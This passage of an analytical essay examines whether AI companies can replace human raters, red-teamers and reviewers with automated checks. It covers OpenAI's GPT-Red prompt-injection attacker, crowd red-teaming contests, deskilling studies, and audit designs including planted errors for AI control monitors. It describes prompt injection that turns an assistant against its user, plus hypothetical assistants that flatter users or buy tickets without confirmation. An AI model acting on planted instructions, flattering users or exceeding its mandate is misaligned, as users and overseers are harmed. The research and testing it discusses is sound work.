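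On the available evidence, AI companies are removing people from some routine rating and paying other people to work on harder items. Many of the dismissed raters can't move into the new jobs, because a generalist cannot become a credit analyst in a few weeks. The change may be worthwhile for oversight where ordinary comparisons had become easy for a model and raters were guessing anyway. But experts in finance and chemistry see only a small part of what a chatbot does. If it became slightly too flattering in everyday conversation, their 400 judgements a day would probably not reveal it.

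## Red-teaming

People who attack a model before its release both search for more examples of known kinds of failure and discover new kinds. Suppose a company is about to launch a travel assistant that it knows might reveal one customer's bookings to another. Testers who try hundreds of ways to make that happen are searching for more examples of a known kind of failure. If one of them notices that the assistant buys non-refundable tickets for people who only asked about the price, and nobody had listed that risk, the tester has discovered a new kind.

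Machines are well suited to searching, because the company can write a program that recognises a leaked booking and let the machine keep trying. Discovery is harder to automate, since nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of, but it may still be possible. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had machines generate varied attack goals as a separate step, which might produce a goal that people had overlooked. But the two main comparisons of people and machines fixed the goals in advance, so they mostly measure searching.

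### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the AI against its user. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that human red-teaming campaigns take a long time to design and run, and produce too few successful attacks to train a model to resist them. So GPT-Red was partly meant to do work that people had never done on the necessary scale.

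OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the hostile instructions come from the user, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier.

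Much of the evidence for this improvement comes from GPT-Red's own attacks, which made up five of the six sets used to test direct prompt injection in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). A model that learns to resist one attacker can remain vulnerable to others. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote in 2025, which is reassuring, but those people could not adapt their attacks to the new model.

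### What the 84 and 13 percent measure

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rerunning a public contest from late 2025, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and the human testers in 13 percent. Each scenario specified the harmful action and where the attacker could insert text, so the contest didn't require discovering a new kind of failure.

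The two sides had different amounts of time and numbers of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. Contestants could try an attack, read the response and revise it before submitting the attack. But GPT-5.1 was added to the contest late and received the fewest attempts of any model, and contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

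GPT-Red had already practised against many OpenAI models. It could also query its target repeatedly through a tool that can return the target's full response and feedback from AI judges. These advantages seem to explain part of the gap. Without access to the target, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people, and with access it did much better.

The 13 percent is probably the success rate of individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that people broke. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average attack success. If 100 people attack every scenario and 13 of them succeed each time, the average is 13 percent even though people have broken every scenario. In the original contest, people broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share of the scenarios it faced. OpenAI used its own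 copy of the contest, which may explain some of the difference.

An average also hides how well the best testers perform. One contestant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A company cutting its team would presumably try to keep that person, so it should compare the machine with the team's best testers.

The two percentages also don't measure how many failures people would find that GPT-Red missed, which is what matters for the company's decision. GPT-Red failed in 16 percent of scenarios. If people broke half of those, keeping human red-teamers would raise the share of scenarios broken from 84 to 92 percent. If people broke none, they would add nothing on this test, though they might still find failures outside it.

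### Did GPT-Red discover anything?

Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red can discover new attack methods. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, GPT-Red found a class of attacks, called "fake chain of thought," that OpenAI's team had never seen. But Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy with the same name among those people used in the 2025 contest. It appeared in nearly 14,000 attempts and had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified.

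The two may differ in detail, and Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, but the overlap still weakens the case that people would have missed it. The attack was also a new way to cause failures OpenAI already knew to look for, such as leaks of private data. It is therefore better evidence that a machine can invent methods of attack than that it can recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

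Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations, images and attempts to obtain prohibited content. The Next Web reports that human testers still catch things it does not.

OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red. The results are evidence that a machine could take over some of the search for known failures, but they do not show that OpenAI has replaced its testers.

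### The Crucible study

An earlier study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), also found that automation did better. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI models, for instance by getting a model to reveal a secret. Users eventually solved a challenge 69.5 percent of the time with automated approaches and 47.6 percent of the time with manual ones, though only about 2 percent of individual attempts succeeded. Only about 5 percent of users automated their attacks.

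Users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined than the rest. Suppose skilled users solve 75 percent of challenges and casual users solve 45 percent, whichever method they use. If skilled users make 80 percent of the automated efforts but only 10 percent of the manual ones, automated efforts will succeed 69 percent of the time and manual ones 48 percent. This nearly matches the gap in the study, even though automation has no effect in this example.

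How the researchers classified sessions may have widened the gap. In a first pass, they labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, so a user who made two attempts and lost interest counted as a failure of manual testing.

Selection could also have made automation look worse than it is. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so they tend to automate harder ones. Only an experiment that randomly assigned users to each method could separate these effects.

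Automation has the advantage of persistence, though. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and most people would have given up by then. If each attempt costs little, a machine can be useful even when its individual attempts are no better than a person's.

The study is weak evidence for removing people, because people wrote the programs. In 187 of the 347 cases that counted as automated, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people choose promising approaches and let software try the variations. All the challenges had a known goal, so the study provides little evidence about discovery.

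### Deciding what counts as a failure

Someone also has to decide whether an unexpected output is a failure. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, described a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in which participants looked for ways a model departed from its published documentation. Because a model's answers vary, participants had to show that a flaw was likely to recur. Software made the repeated tests less tedious, but a team of judges worked throughout the weekend to assess every report by hand.

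CSET says people are still needed because automation software cannot decide which failures a test should look for, and because people often disagree or are unsure about what counts as harm. Current models could probably assess many of the reports from the 2024 exercise. They would have more trouble when the documentation didn't cover the behaviour, because someone would then have to decide what the developer should allow. A model can advise on that, but the developer is responsible for the decision.

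This is an argument for keeping a few people with authority rather than a large team. Once staff at the travel company decide that the assistant must never buy a ticket without confirmation, software can test thousands of conversations against the new rule. OpenAI similarly retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because red-teaming has no standard definition of success. But without a standard, human testers are just as hard to judge as automated ones.

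One way to compare human and automated red-teamers on discovery would be to plant several hidden faults in a model and give both sides the same budget, without telling either what to look for. Judges who did not know the source of each report would then count the kinds of fault each side found. The faults would have to be varied and realistic, but even a small test would be more informative about discovery than another contest with fixed goals.

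Automated red-teaming can be harder on sensitive subjects because a model that refuses dangerous requests may also refuse to help test whether another model would answer them. OpenAI can avoid this problem by using internal "helpful-only" models, which are trained without the usual refusals, and Wallace and colleagues used one as the attacker in some experiments. Outside testers may not have such a model, so they may depend more on human specialists for subjects like biological weapons. These specialists are also better placed to judge whether an answer would really help someone carry out an attack.

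### Time, staff and access

There is little public evidence on whether AI companies have reduced human red-teaming. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June, including after its release in May. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI describes "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" and new rounds with its latest automated attackers. That description doesn't include the number of outside testers, so it doesn't show whether the number has changed.

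Press reports in 2025 said that OpenAI had shortened its testing before release. A company can still search well for known failures in less time by running more automated attacks at once. Shorter testing is more worrying for the discovery of new failures, since people may need weeks to learn how a model behaves and notice something odd. The pressure to hurry existed before GPT-Red. Zhang-Wei Hong, who led earlier research on automated red-teaming, told MIT CSAIL that lengthy testing "is not going to be sustainable" for models that developers want to update in rapidly changing conditions.

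Companies have also kept paying people to attack their models since GPT-Red appeared. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan ran further rounds of its contest in July and August 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its partners. Reflection, the developer of Beam, and other AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week public competition that offers large prizes for successful attacks.

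These contests suggest that machines may not be much cheaper than people. The 2025 contest offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 in prizes for each. The organisers had other costs, but training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. A developer has to spread that expense over very many attacks before the machine becomes cheaper than people.

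Contests are cheap partly because entrants risk earning nothing. The prize fund averaged $86 per contestant for a three-week event. A company could therefore keep human red-teaming while replacing secure jobs with occasional prizes. Prizes might be enough for finding known failures, where organisers can easily recognise a winning attack, but they give people little reason to look for anything the rules don't reward.

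Some outside testers are getting closer access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. It should give assessors a better chance of finding failures that aren't already listed than a contest where they can only send text to an anonymous model.

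OpenAI also influences what outside assessors look for and when they publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company has named four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for assessors to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable if publishing a weakness would help attackers. But a list of areas can leave out failures that nobody has thought of, so assessors also need permission to investigate things that aren't on it.

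## How the ability to check without AI is lost

Removing human reviewers too early would do less damage if organisations could easily bring them back. The fourth premise in the argument for worry is that they can't, because people who stop checking get worse at it and take a long time to recover. This matters when the automated check stops working and someone has to find the errors without it. The service might go down, for instance, or the software under review might have changed in ways nobody tested the check on.

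### Deference, lost context and lost skill

Suppose an engineer who has worked alongside an AI reviewer for two years approves a change that miscalculates refunds. The engineer may have deferred to the AI, which had already approved the change. Or they may have lost track of the project and missed that the refund rules changed last month. They may also have lost the ability to spot such a mistake, even with all the relevant information.

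An engineer who misses errors when reviewing with an AI may be deferring to its verdicts, may have lost track of the project, or may have lost the skill of checking. A manager can tell which by giving the engineer new cases without the AI's verdicts. If the engineer catches the errors, the problem was deference. If they catch them only after a briefing on the project, they had lost track of it. If they still miss errors they used to catch, they have lost the skill. Removing the verdicts ends the deference, and a briefing can restore context, but rebuilding a skill may take months.

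### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan model the loss of skill. As before, they measure a reviewer's skill and the automated checker by how much each adds to the square of *d′*. The more evidence an organisation already has from either source, the less it usually gains from any extra. Suppose training raises a reviewer's skill from 2 to 3 in these units, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. With the weakest and strongest checkers from their simulation, their formula gives these detection rates:

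| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44% | 56% |
| Weak checker | 68% | 76% |
| Strong checker | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The training adds 12 percentage points during an outage but only about a tenth of a point while the strong checker is working. An organisation with a strong checker therefore has less reason to pay for the training.

In the simulation, an organisation decides in each period how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much separate training to buy. People lose 15 percent of their skill per period. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. Gan and Gan compare three organisations whose checkers have been working for a long time and then fail:

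| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated from invented parameters, not measured in real reviewers. In the model, people with no training for the task would catch about 13 percent of errors, so the organisation with the strong checker has kept very little skill. It starts to rebuild that skill as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods it is only 6 points behind the organisation with the weak checker. This recovery is probably optimistic, because training in the simulation starts to help in the next period. Gan and Gan also don't tie a period to a length of time, so the ten periods could be weeks or years.

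All three organisations let skills fade because maintaining them costs more than it is worth on average, even though they bear all the harm from the errors they miss. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. A weak reserve of skill therefore does not prove that an organisation has made a mistake.

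The reserve is even weaker when an organisation bears only part of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it.

The favourable long-run average also depends on errors arriving at a steady rate. A major software update might disable the checker and introduce bugs at the same time. An attacker who knew an outage was coming could wait for it and act while 78.5 percent of errors were getting through.

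The main result doesn't always hold. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by pointing to suspicious code that only an expert can interpret. In the model, expertise can also become more valuable when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and catches fewer than half of the errors. The result also depends on people adding information while the checker works. If an organisation has already taken its people out of routine review, a better checker does not by itself reduce the value of their skill, but their daily work no longer gives them practice. The reserve also need not shrink if skills last without practice, or if training cheaply replaces the lost practice.

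### The delay before retraining helps

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff if the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the staff would need in the meantime. Suppose they need a skill level of 1 to meet the detection target without the checker, they lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. They then have to get through the current period and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and they miss the target in every period after the first. To still have a skill level of 1 in the fourth period, they have to start at 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372.

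A team that starts out catching half of all errors will catch about 41 percent in the last of the four periods, assuming the false-alarm rate and untrained ability from the simulation. To meet a target of catching half in that last period, it has to start at about 60 percent.

Longer training makes the problem much worse. If training takes eight periods, the organisation would have to start with more than twice the skill it needs. It can start with less if trainees are about to qualify, if it can bring in experienced help, or if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice.

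### Doctors who work with AI

The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for finding growths in late 2021. The system was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards.

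The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so a lower rate could mean there were fewer to find. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

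Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre UK that the extra work may also have made the doctors tired or hurried (reprinted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

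Other details of the study also make a general loss of skill less likely. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Much of the overall drop came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell by 15.1 points. The 14 male doctors' rate fell by 2.9 points, a drop that could be due to chance. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Busier doctors or different patients could explain lower detection both with and without the AI, though too much reliance on the AI could also produce this pattern.

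A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors lost skill after working with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal, which was not significantly different from their initial rate.

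When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of ability may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, an AI outage during routine use would resemble the Polish study, and a lasting return to human review would resemble the Norwegian one.

The Norwegian trial is also too small to be very reassuring. Its margin of error allows for a drop of about 5 points in the experienced doctors' rate, nearly as much as in Poland. The AI made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

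*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over three years at a Japanese hospital. Only half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI, so the doctors probably got plenty of practice without it. They may also have improved with experience during that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

In all three studies, the doctors went on examining every patient themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about a moderator who has not judged a post for a year. Gan and Gan cite older research which found that skills fade when people stop using them, and fade faster for mental tasks than for physical ones.

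### Pilots and programmers

Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues, who found that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that flying by hand requires. This is discouraging for reviewers, because judging a post or a code change is almost entirely mental work. In a separate study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Pilots who choose to fly by hand more often may already be better at it, but the result suggests that long experience alone is not enough to keep the skill.

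In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government audit found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often they did. An organisation could easily make the same mistake with its reviewers, by encouraging them to practise checking without AI but not tracking how often they do.

AI can also keep people from learning a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points), and they were not significantly faster at the tasks.

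The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill closest to a reviewer's job. Programmers without the chatbot made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The way people used the chatbot seemed to matter too. The four who had it do all the coding averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more motivated learners may have asked better questions.

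Both authors have ties to Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result runs against the company's commercial interest. But the participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* acknowledges that the quiz may not predict their long-term skill. The experiment also shows that people learned less about something new, not that they lost skills they already had.

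Evidence on a larger scale is hard to get. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they are learning, while experiments can measure learning only in small groups. Surveys are a poor substitute. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in verifying answers to hard problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent over three rounds as they came to use AI more. They may have become worse at verifying answers, or they may only have become more realistic about their ability.

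*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for skill loss as one contested study, a template from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. That seems fair. Checking skills plausibly fade without use, but nobody has shown how fast this happens to people who review AI's work.

### The Missing Junior Loop

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation will leave too few people to replace them, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing its routine parts alongside experts. Once a machine does the routine work more cheaply, companies have less reason to hire juniors, and fewer people gain the experience needed to check the machine's work.

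Catalini and colleagues express the change in the stock of human experience with a formula that amounts to

*aE*ᵞ(*W* + *σP*)¹⁻ᵞ − *fS*

Here *E* is time spent on education, *W* is time spent on routine work and *P* is time spent on simulated practice. *σ* measures how realistic the simulation is, from 0 to 1, and *γ* is the importance of theory relative to practice. *S* is the existing stock of experience, *f* is the rate at which it fades, and *a* is the speed of learning. If theory and practice matter equally and routine work falls by three-quarters, the inflow of new experience halves. Simulations half as useful as real work could make up for this, but people would need two hours of simulation for every hour of work lost.

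In Catalini and colleagues' formula, someone with no practice gains no experience, however much they study. This result comes from the kind of formula they chose, not from data. The formula also leaves out what people learn by checking. If juniors learned by reviewing an AI's code and later finding out which of their verdicts were wrong, less of the ability to check would be lost than the theory implies.

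Simulated practice has some support from medicine, where a review cited by Gan and Gan found that deliberate practice on simulators taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. An AI could generate large numbers of realistic examples of faulty code or borderline posts, but trainees would learn to recognise only the kinds of error that a person or model had included.

The employment evidence is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the theory, but hiring can fall for other reasons, and a shortage of experts would take years to appear. But Shen and Tamkin cite several studies in which the least experienced workers gained the most from AI, which could make juniors more attractive to employers. At the software company that He and colleagues studied,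 the number of code reviewers grew by half while AI use expanded, though they reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

Companies that hire only experts depend on other employers to train new ones. xAI's credit analysts and portfolio managers presumably trained at banks and investment firms. Each company can save money by recruiting people trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, the supply of experts runs out. No single company bears the full cost of cutting its own trainee jobs, so the incentive problem in the second premise applies to the loss of expertise as well as to errors.

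### Can an organisation bring its reviewers back?

How easily an organisation can bring back human reviewers depends on how it removed them. YouTube brought reviewers back within months in 2020, but it had sent them home rather than dismissed them. If an organisation dismisses its reviewers, some will have taken other jobs by the time it wants them back. If it used a contractor and let the contract lapse, the contractor may have moved its trained staff to another client or let them go. Closing junior posts does the slowest damage, because the organisation may not notice until it needs a senior reviewer and nobody has had time to gain the experience.

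Some roles are also easier to refill than others. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a large AI conference where experts review submitted papers. Its list of reviewers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, partly because of a new requirement to review. The number of senior experts who weigh conflicting reviews grew by only 32 percent, more slowly than the number of papers. A platform that needed human reviewers again could probably find ordinary moderators within weeks, but might wait much longer for someone who can settle disputed cases in a rare language.

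The cost of rebuilding a review team can make it sensible to wait before removing reviewers, even when removal will probably be right. Suppose a company would save $100,000 by dismissing its reviewers now instead of testing the automated check for another year, but there is a 20 percent chance that the check is inadequate. If it is, the company would have to spend $200,000 rebuilding the team, and errors in the meantime would do $400,000 of harm. The expected cost of dismissing the reviewers now is 20 percent of $600,000, or $120,000. This is more than the $100,000 saved, so it is better to wait.

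If the company bears only 30 percent of the harm, its own expected cost is $64,000, and it will dismiss the reviewers now. But if it could rehire the same people within days, with little harm in the meantime, dismissing them now might be better for everyone.

An organisation can also have a small group keep practising checking without AI. In Gan and Gan's model, the total cost for the organisation with the strong checker rises by about 15 percent if it keeps enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. The other two organisations incur no extra cost because they would keep that much skill anyway.

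An organisation without such a reserve could become stricter during an outage. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent, it would catch 50.6 percent of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5 percent. A platform that did this would wrongly flag four times as many acceptable posts. A software company has the easier option of holding back its code changes until the checker works again, but a platform can't do that with posts that are already online.

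A second automated check could make a reserve of human reviewers unnecessary if it still works when the main check fails and catches enough errors on its own. Two checks that depend on the same AI provider might stop working at the same time. If the main check fails because the work has changed, a second model with similar training may fail too, so the organisation also has to test it on unfamiliar cases.

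## Safeguards an organisation can adopt

An organisation can measure what its automated check misses and keep enough skilled people to take over if the check proves inadequate. No safeguard changes the first premise of the argument for concern, that machines check more cheaply than people.

### Removing reviewers in stages

Staged removal weakens the third premise, that the usual measures can miss the errors that matter most. The organisation gives the automated check more freedom only as evidence accumulates, and it decides beforehand which results would make it stop. Vercel's code-review trial, described earlier, worked this way. Utah is using stages for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs:

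1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues renewals itself, and physicians review them soon afterwards.
3. Physicians review a random sample.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), Doctronic must show that its system is safe in one stage before starting the next. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in the first stage after seven months. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. The company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), had cited a study of urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's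 99.2 percent of the time. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a company that relied on the earlier study would have expected far fewer disagreements.

Each stage also has to include enough cases to show that serious mistakes are rare. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the first stage at 250 patients and the second at 1,000. With one renewal per patient and no serious mistakes, the 3/*n* rule would exclude a mistake rate above 1.2 percent after the first stage and above 0.3 percent after the second. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases in the second stage. If those 100 cases contained no serious mistakes, the rule would exclude only rates above 3 percent. Utah's newer pilot for acne prescriptions ends prior approval after just 100 patients,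 according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The organisation should choose its measure of success in advance, as well as the threshold. Doctronic's results include a second, higher figure, the 97 percent of cases in which at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. A second opinion is reasonable here, because the first physician had usually asked for more information rather than found a mistake. But this measure would be a lenient stop condition. If each physician independently overlooks 30 percent of unsafe renewals, accepting either one's approval lets 51 percent through.

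The main cost of staged removal is paying for both the reviewers and the machine for some months. Staged removal fails if the limits are too loose, as Vercel's limit on reverts was, or if the organisation has already dismissed the reviewers it would need to return to an earlier stage.

### Auditing what the machine passes

Even a good trial goes out of date, so an organisation also needs a permanent sampling audit. The audit, too, weakens the premise about measurement. People judge a random sample of the items that the automated check passed, without seeing its verdicts. They also judge a smaller sample of flagged items to find false alarms. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) used a similar procedure to check software that selected research papers. Its author took random samples of the papers the software had kept and discarded, shuffled them, and judged them with the software's labels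 hidden.

If 1 in 1,000 passed items is faulty, people have to check 10,000 to find about ten faults. At $10 per item, this costs $100,000. For a company that passes a million items a year, that is 1 percent of the cost of reviewing everything. Ten faults give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

The audit can also provide a stop condition. Suppose the company will restore human review if it finds 18 or more faults in the sample. This would happen about 1.4 percent of the time if the true fault rate is still 1 in 1,000, and about 70 percent of the time if the rate has doubled.

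Sampling by risk makes better use of the same 10,000 checks. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a limited number of human labels among groups of items. If the organisation knows how hard each group is, the best number of labels for a group is proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

Difficulty here means how much the human verdicts still vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. A group should get twice as many labels if it is four times as difficult or if accuracy there is four times as important, and half as many if its labels cost four times as much.

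Suppose that 1,000 of the million passed items are faulty, and that the riskiest 5 percent of items contain 600 of those faults. To estimate the total number of faults, the rule divides the audit like this:

| Group | Passed items | Faults | Items sampled | Faults expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 50,000 | 600 | 2,200 | 26.4 |
| Rest | 950,000 | 400 | 7,800 | 3.3 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 29.7 |

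The company can expect to find about 30 faults instead of 10, and its estimate of the total is as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 16,000 items. It has to weight the results because each risky item in the sample represents about 23 passed items, while each of the others represents about 122. Without the weights, the company would estimate the fault rate at 3 per 1,000, three times the true figure.

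Most of the sample still comes from the items that look safe, because errors missed by the risk score can only be found there. The sample within each group also has to be random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports an audit in which people checked the first rows of a list that was not in random order. Five of the list's seven real cases were in the first 22 rows, so the software's flags looked more accurate than they were.

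In practice, nobody knows each group's difficulty at the start, so Ye and colleagues propose learning it during the audit. After a few labels from each group, their method assigns each new label to the group where it seems likely to reduce uncertainty most per dollar. It also allows for groups that may look easy only by luck. This matters when faults are rare. If 1 in 1,000 items is faulty, the first 100 will contain no faults about 90 percent of the time.

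In a simulation, the method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer labels to reach the same accuracy as giving every group the same number of labels. On a real survey of over 2,000 people, it needed up to 4.5 percent fewer. The saving was small even though the hardest survey question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, partly because the square root reduces a tenfold difference in difficulty to about a threefold difference in labels. The survey involved estimating average answers, so we don't yet know how many labels the method would save in a search for rare faults.

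*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also combines cheap model ratings of every item with human ratings of some, and uses how well the model predicts the human ratings to calculate how many are needed. In an audit of passed items, the model has to give each one a graded score. A bare "pass" is the same for all of them, so it can't help predict which ones a person would reject.

An organisation also has to decide when people should check an AI agent's work during a long task. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) shows that a fixed number of checks should be closer together near the start. The proof assumes that each check takes more effort as the work grows, and that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone. Luo and Ding tested the idea on literature reviews and web pages, where people mainly steer the work,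 so it may not suit a search for hidden faults.

### Planting errors for people and machines

A sampling audit counts only the faults that the auditors notice. Seeded errors reveal how many they miss, and so weaken the same premise about measurement. A test could work like this:

1. Staff choose the kinds of error that matter most, such as credible threats or leaks of customer data.
2. They take items that someone has already verified and insert one known error into each, leaving other verified items unchanged to measure false alarms.
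3. They mix these items into the normal queue, with a safeguard that stops any of them from reaching users.
4. They score the machine alone, the people alone, and both together.

Suppose the machine catches 90 of 100 seeded errors and the auditors, working alone, catch 60, including 3 of the 10 that the machine missed. The auditors' added detection is 3 percent. The test can also be used to estimate how many faults an audit missed. If these auditors, who catch 60 percent of seeded errors, find six real faults in a sample, there were probably about ten. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as seeded ones. It may be too low because the faults in an audit have already got past the machine, and the auditors caught only 3 of the 10 seeded errors that did.

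Software engineers have planted faults to check their tests since the 1970s, and Anthropic used planted commands to show how few dangerous requests people refuse. Gan and Gan suggest planting mistakes, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test, in research that AI systems produce. They think planting could also be useful in AI control, where a trusted model selects suspicious outputs for people to audit. Such schemes assume that the auditors recognise every attack they examine. Developers already write attacks to test these schemes, so they could use the same attacks to test the auditors.

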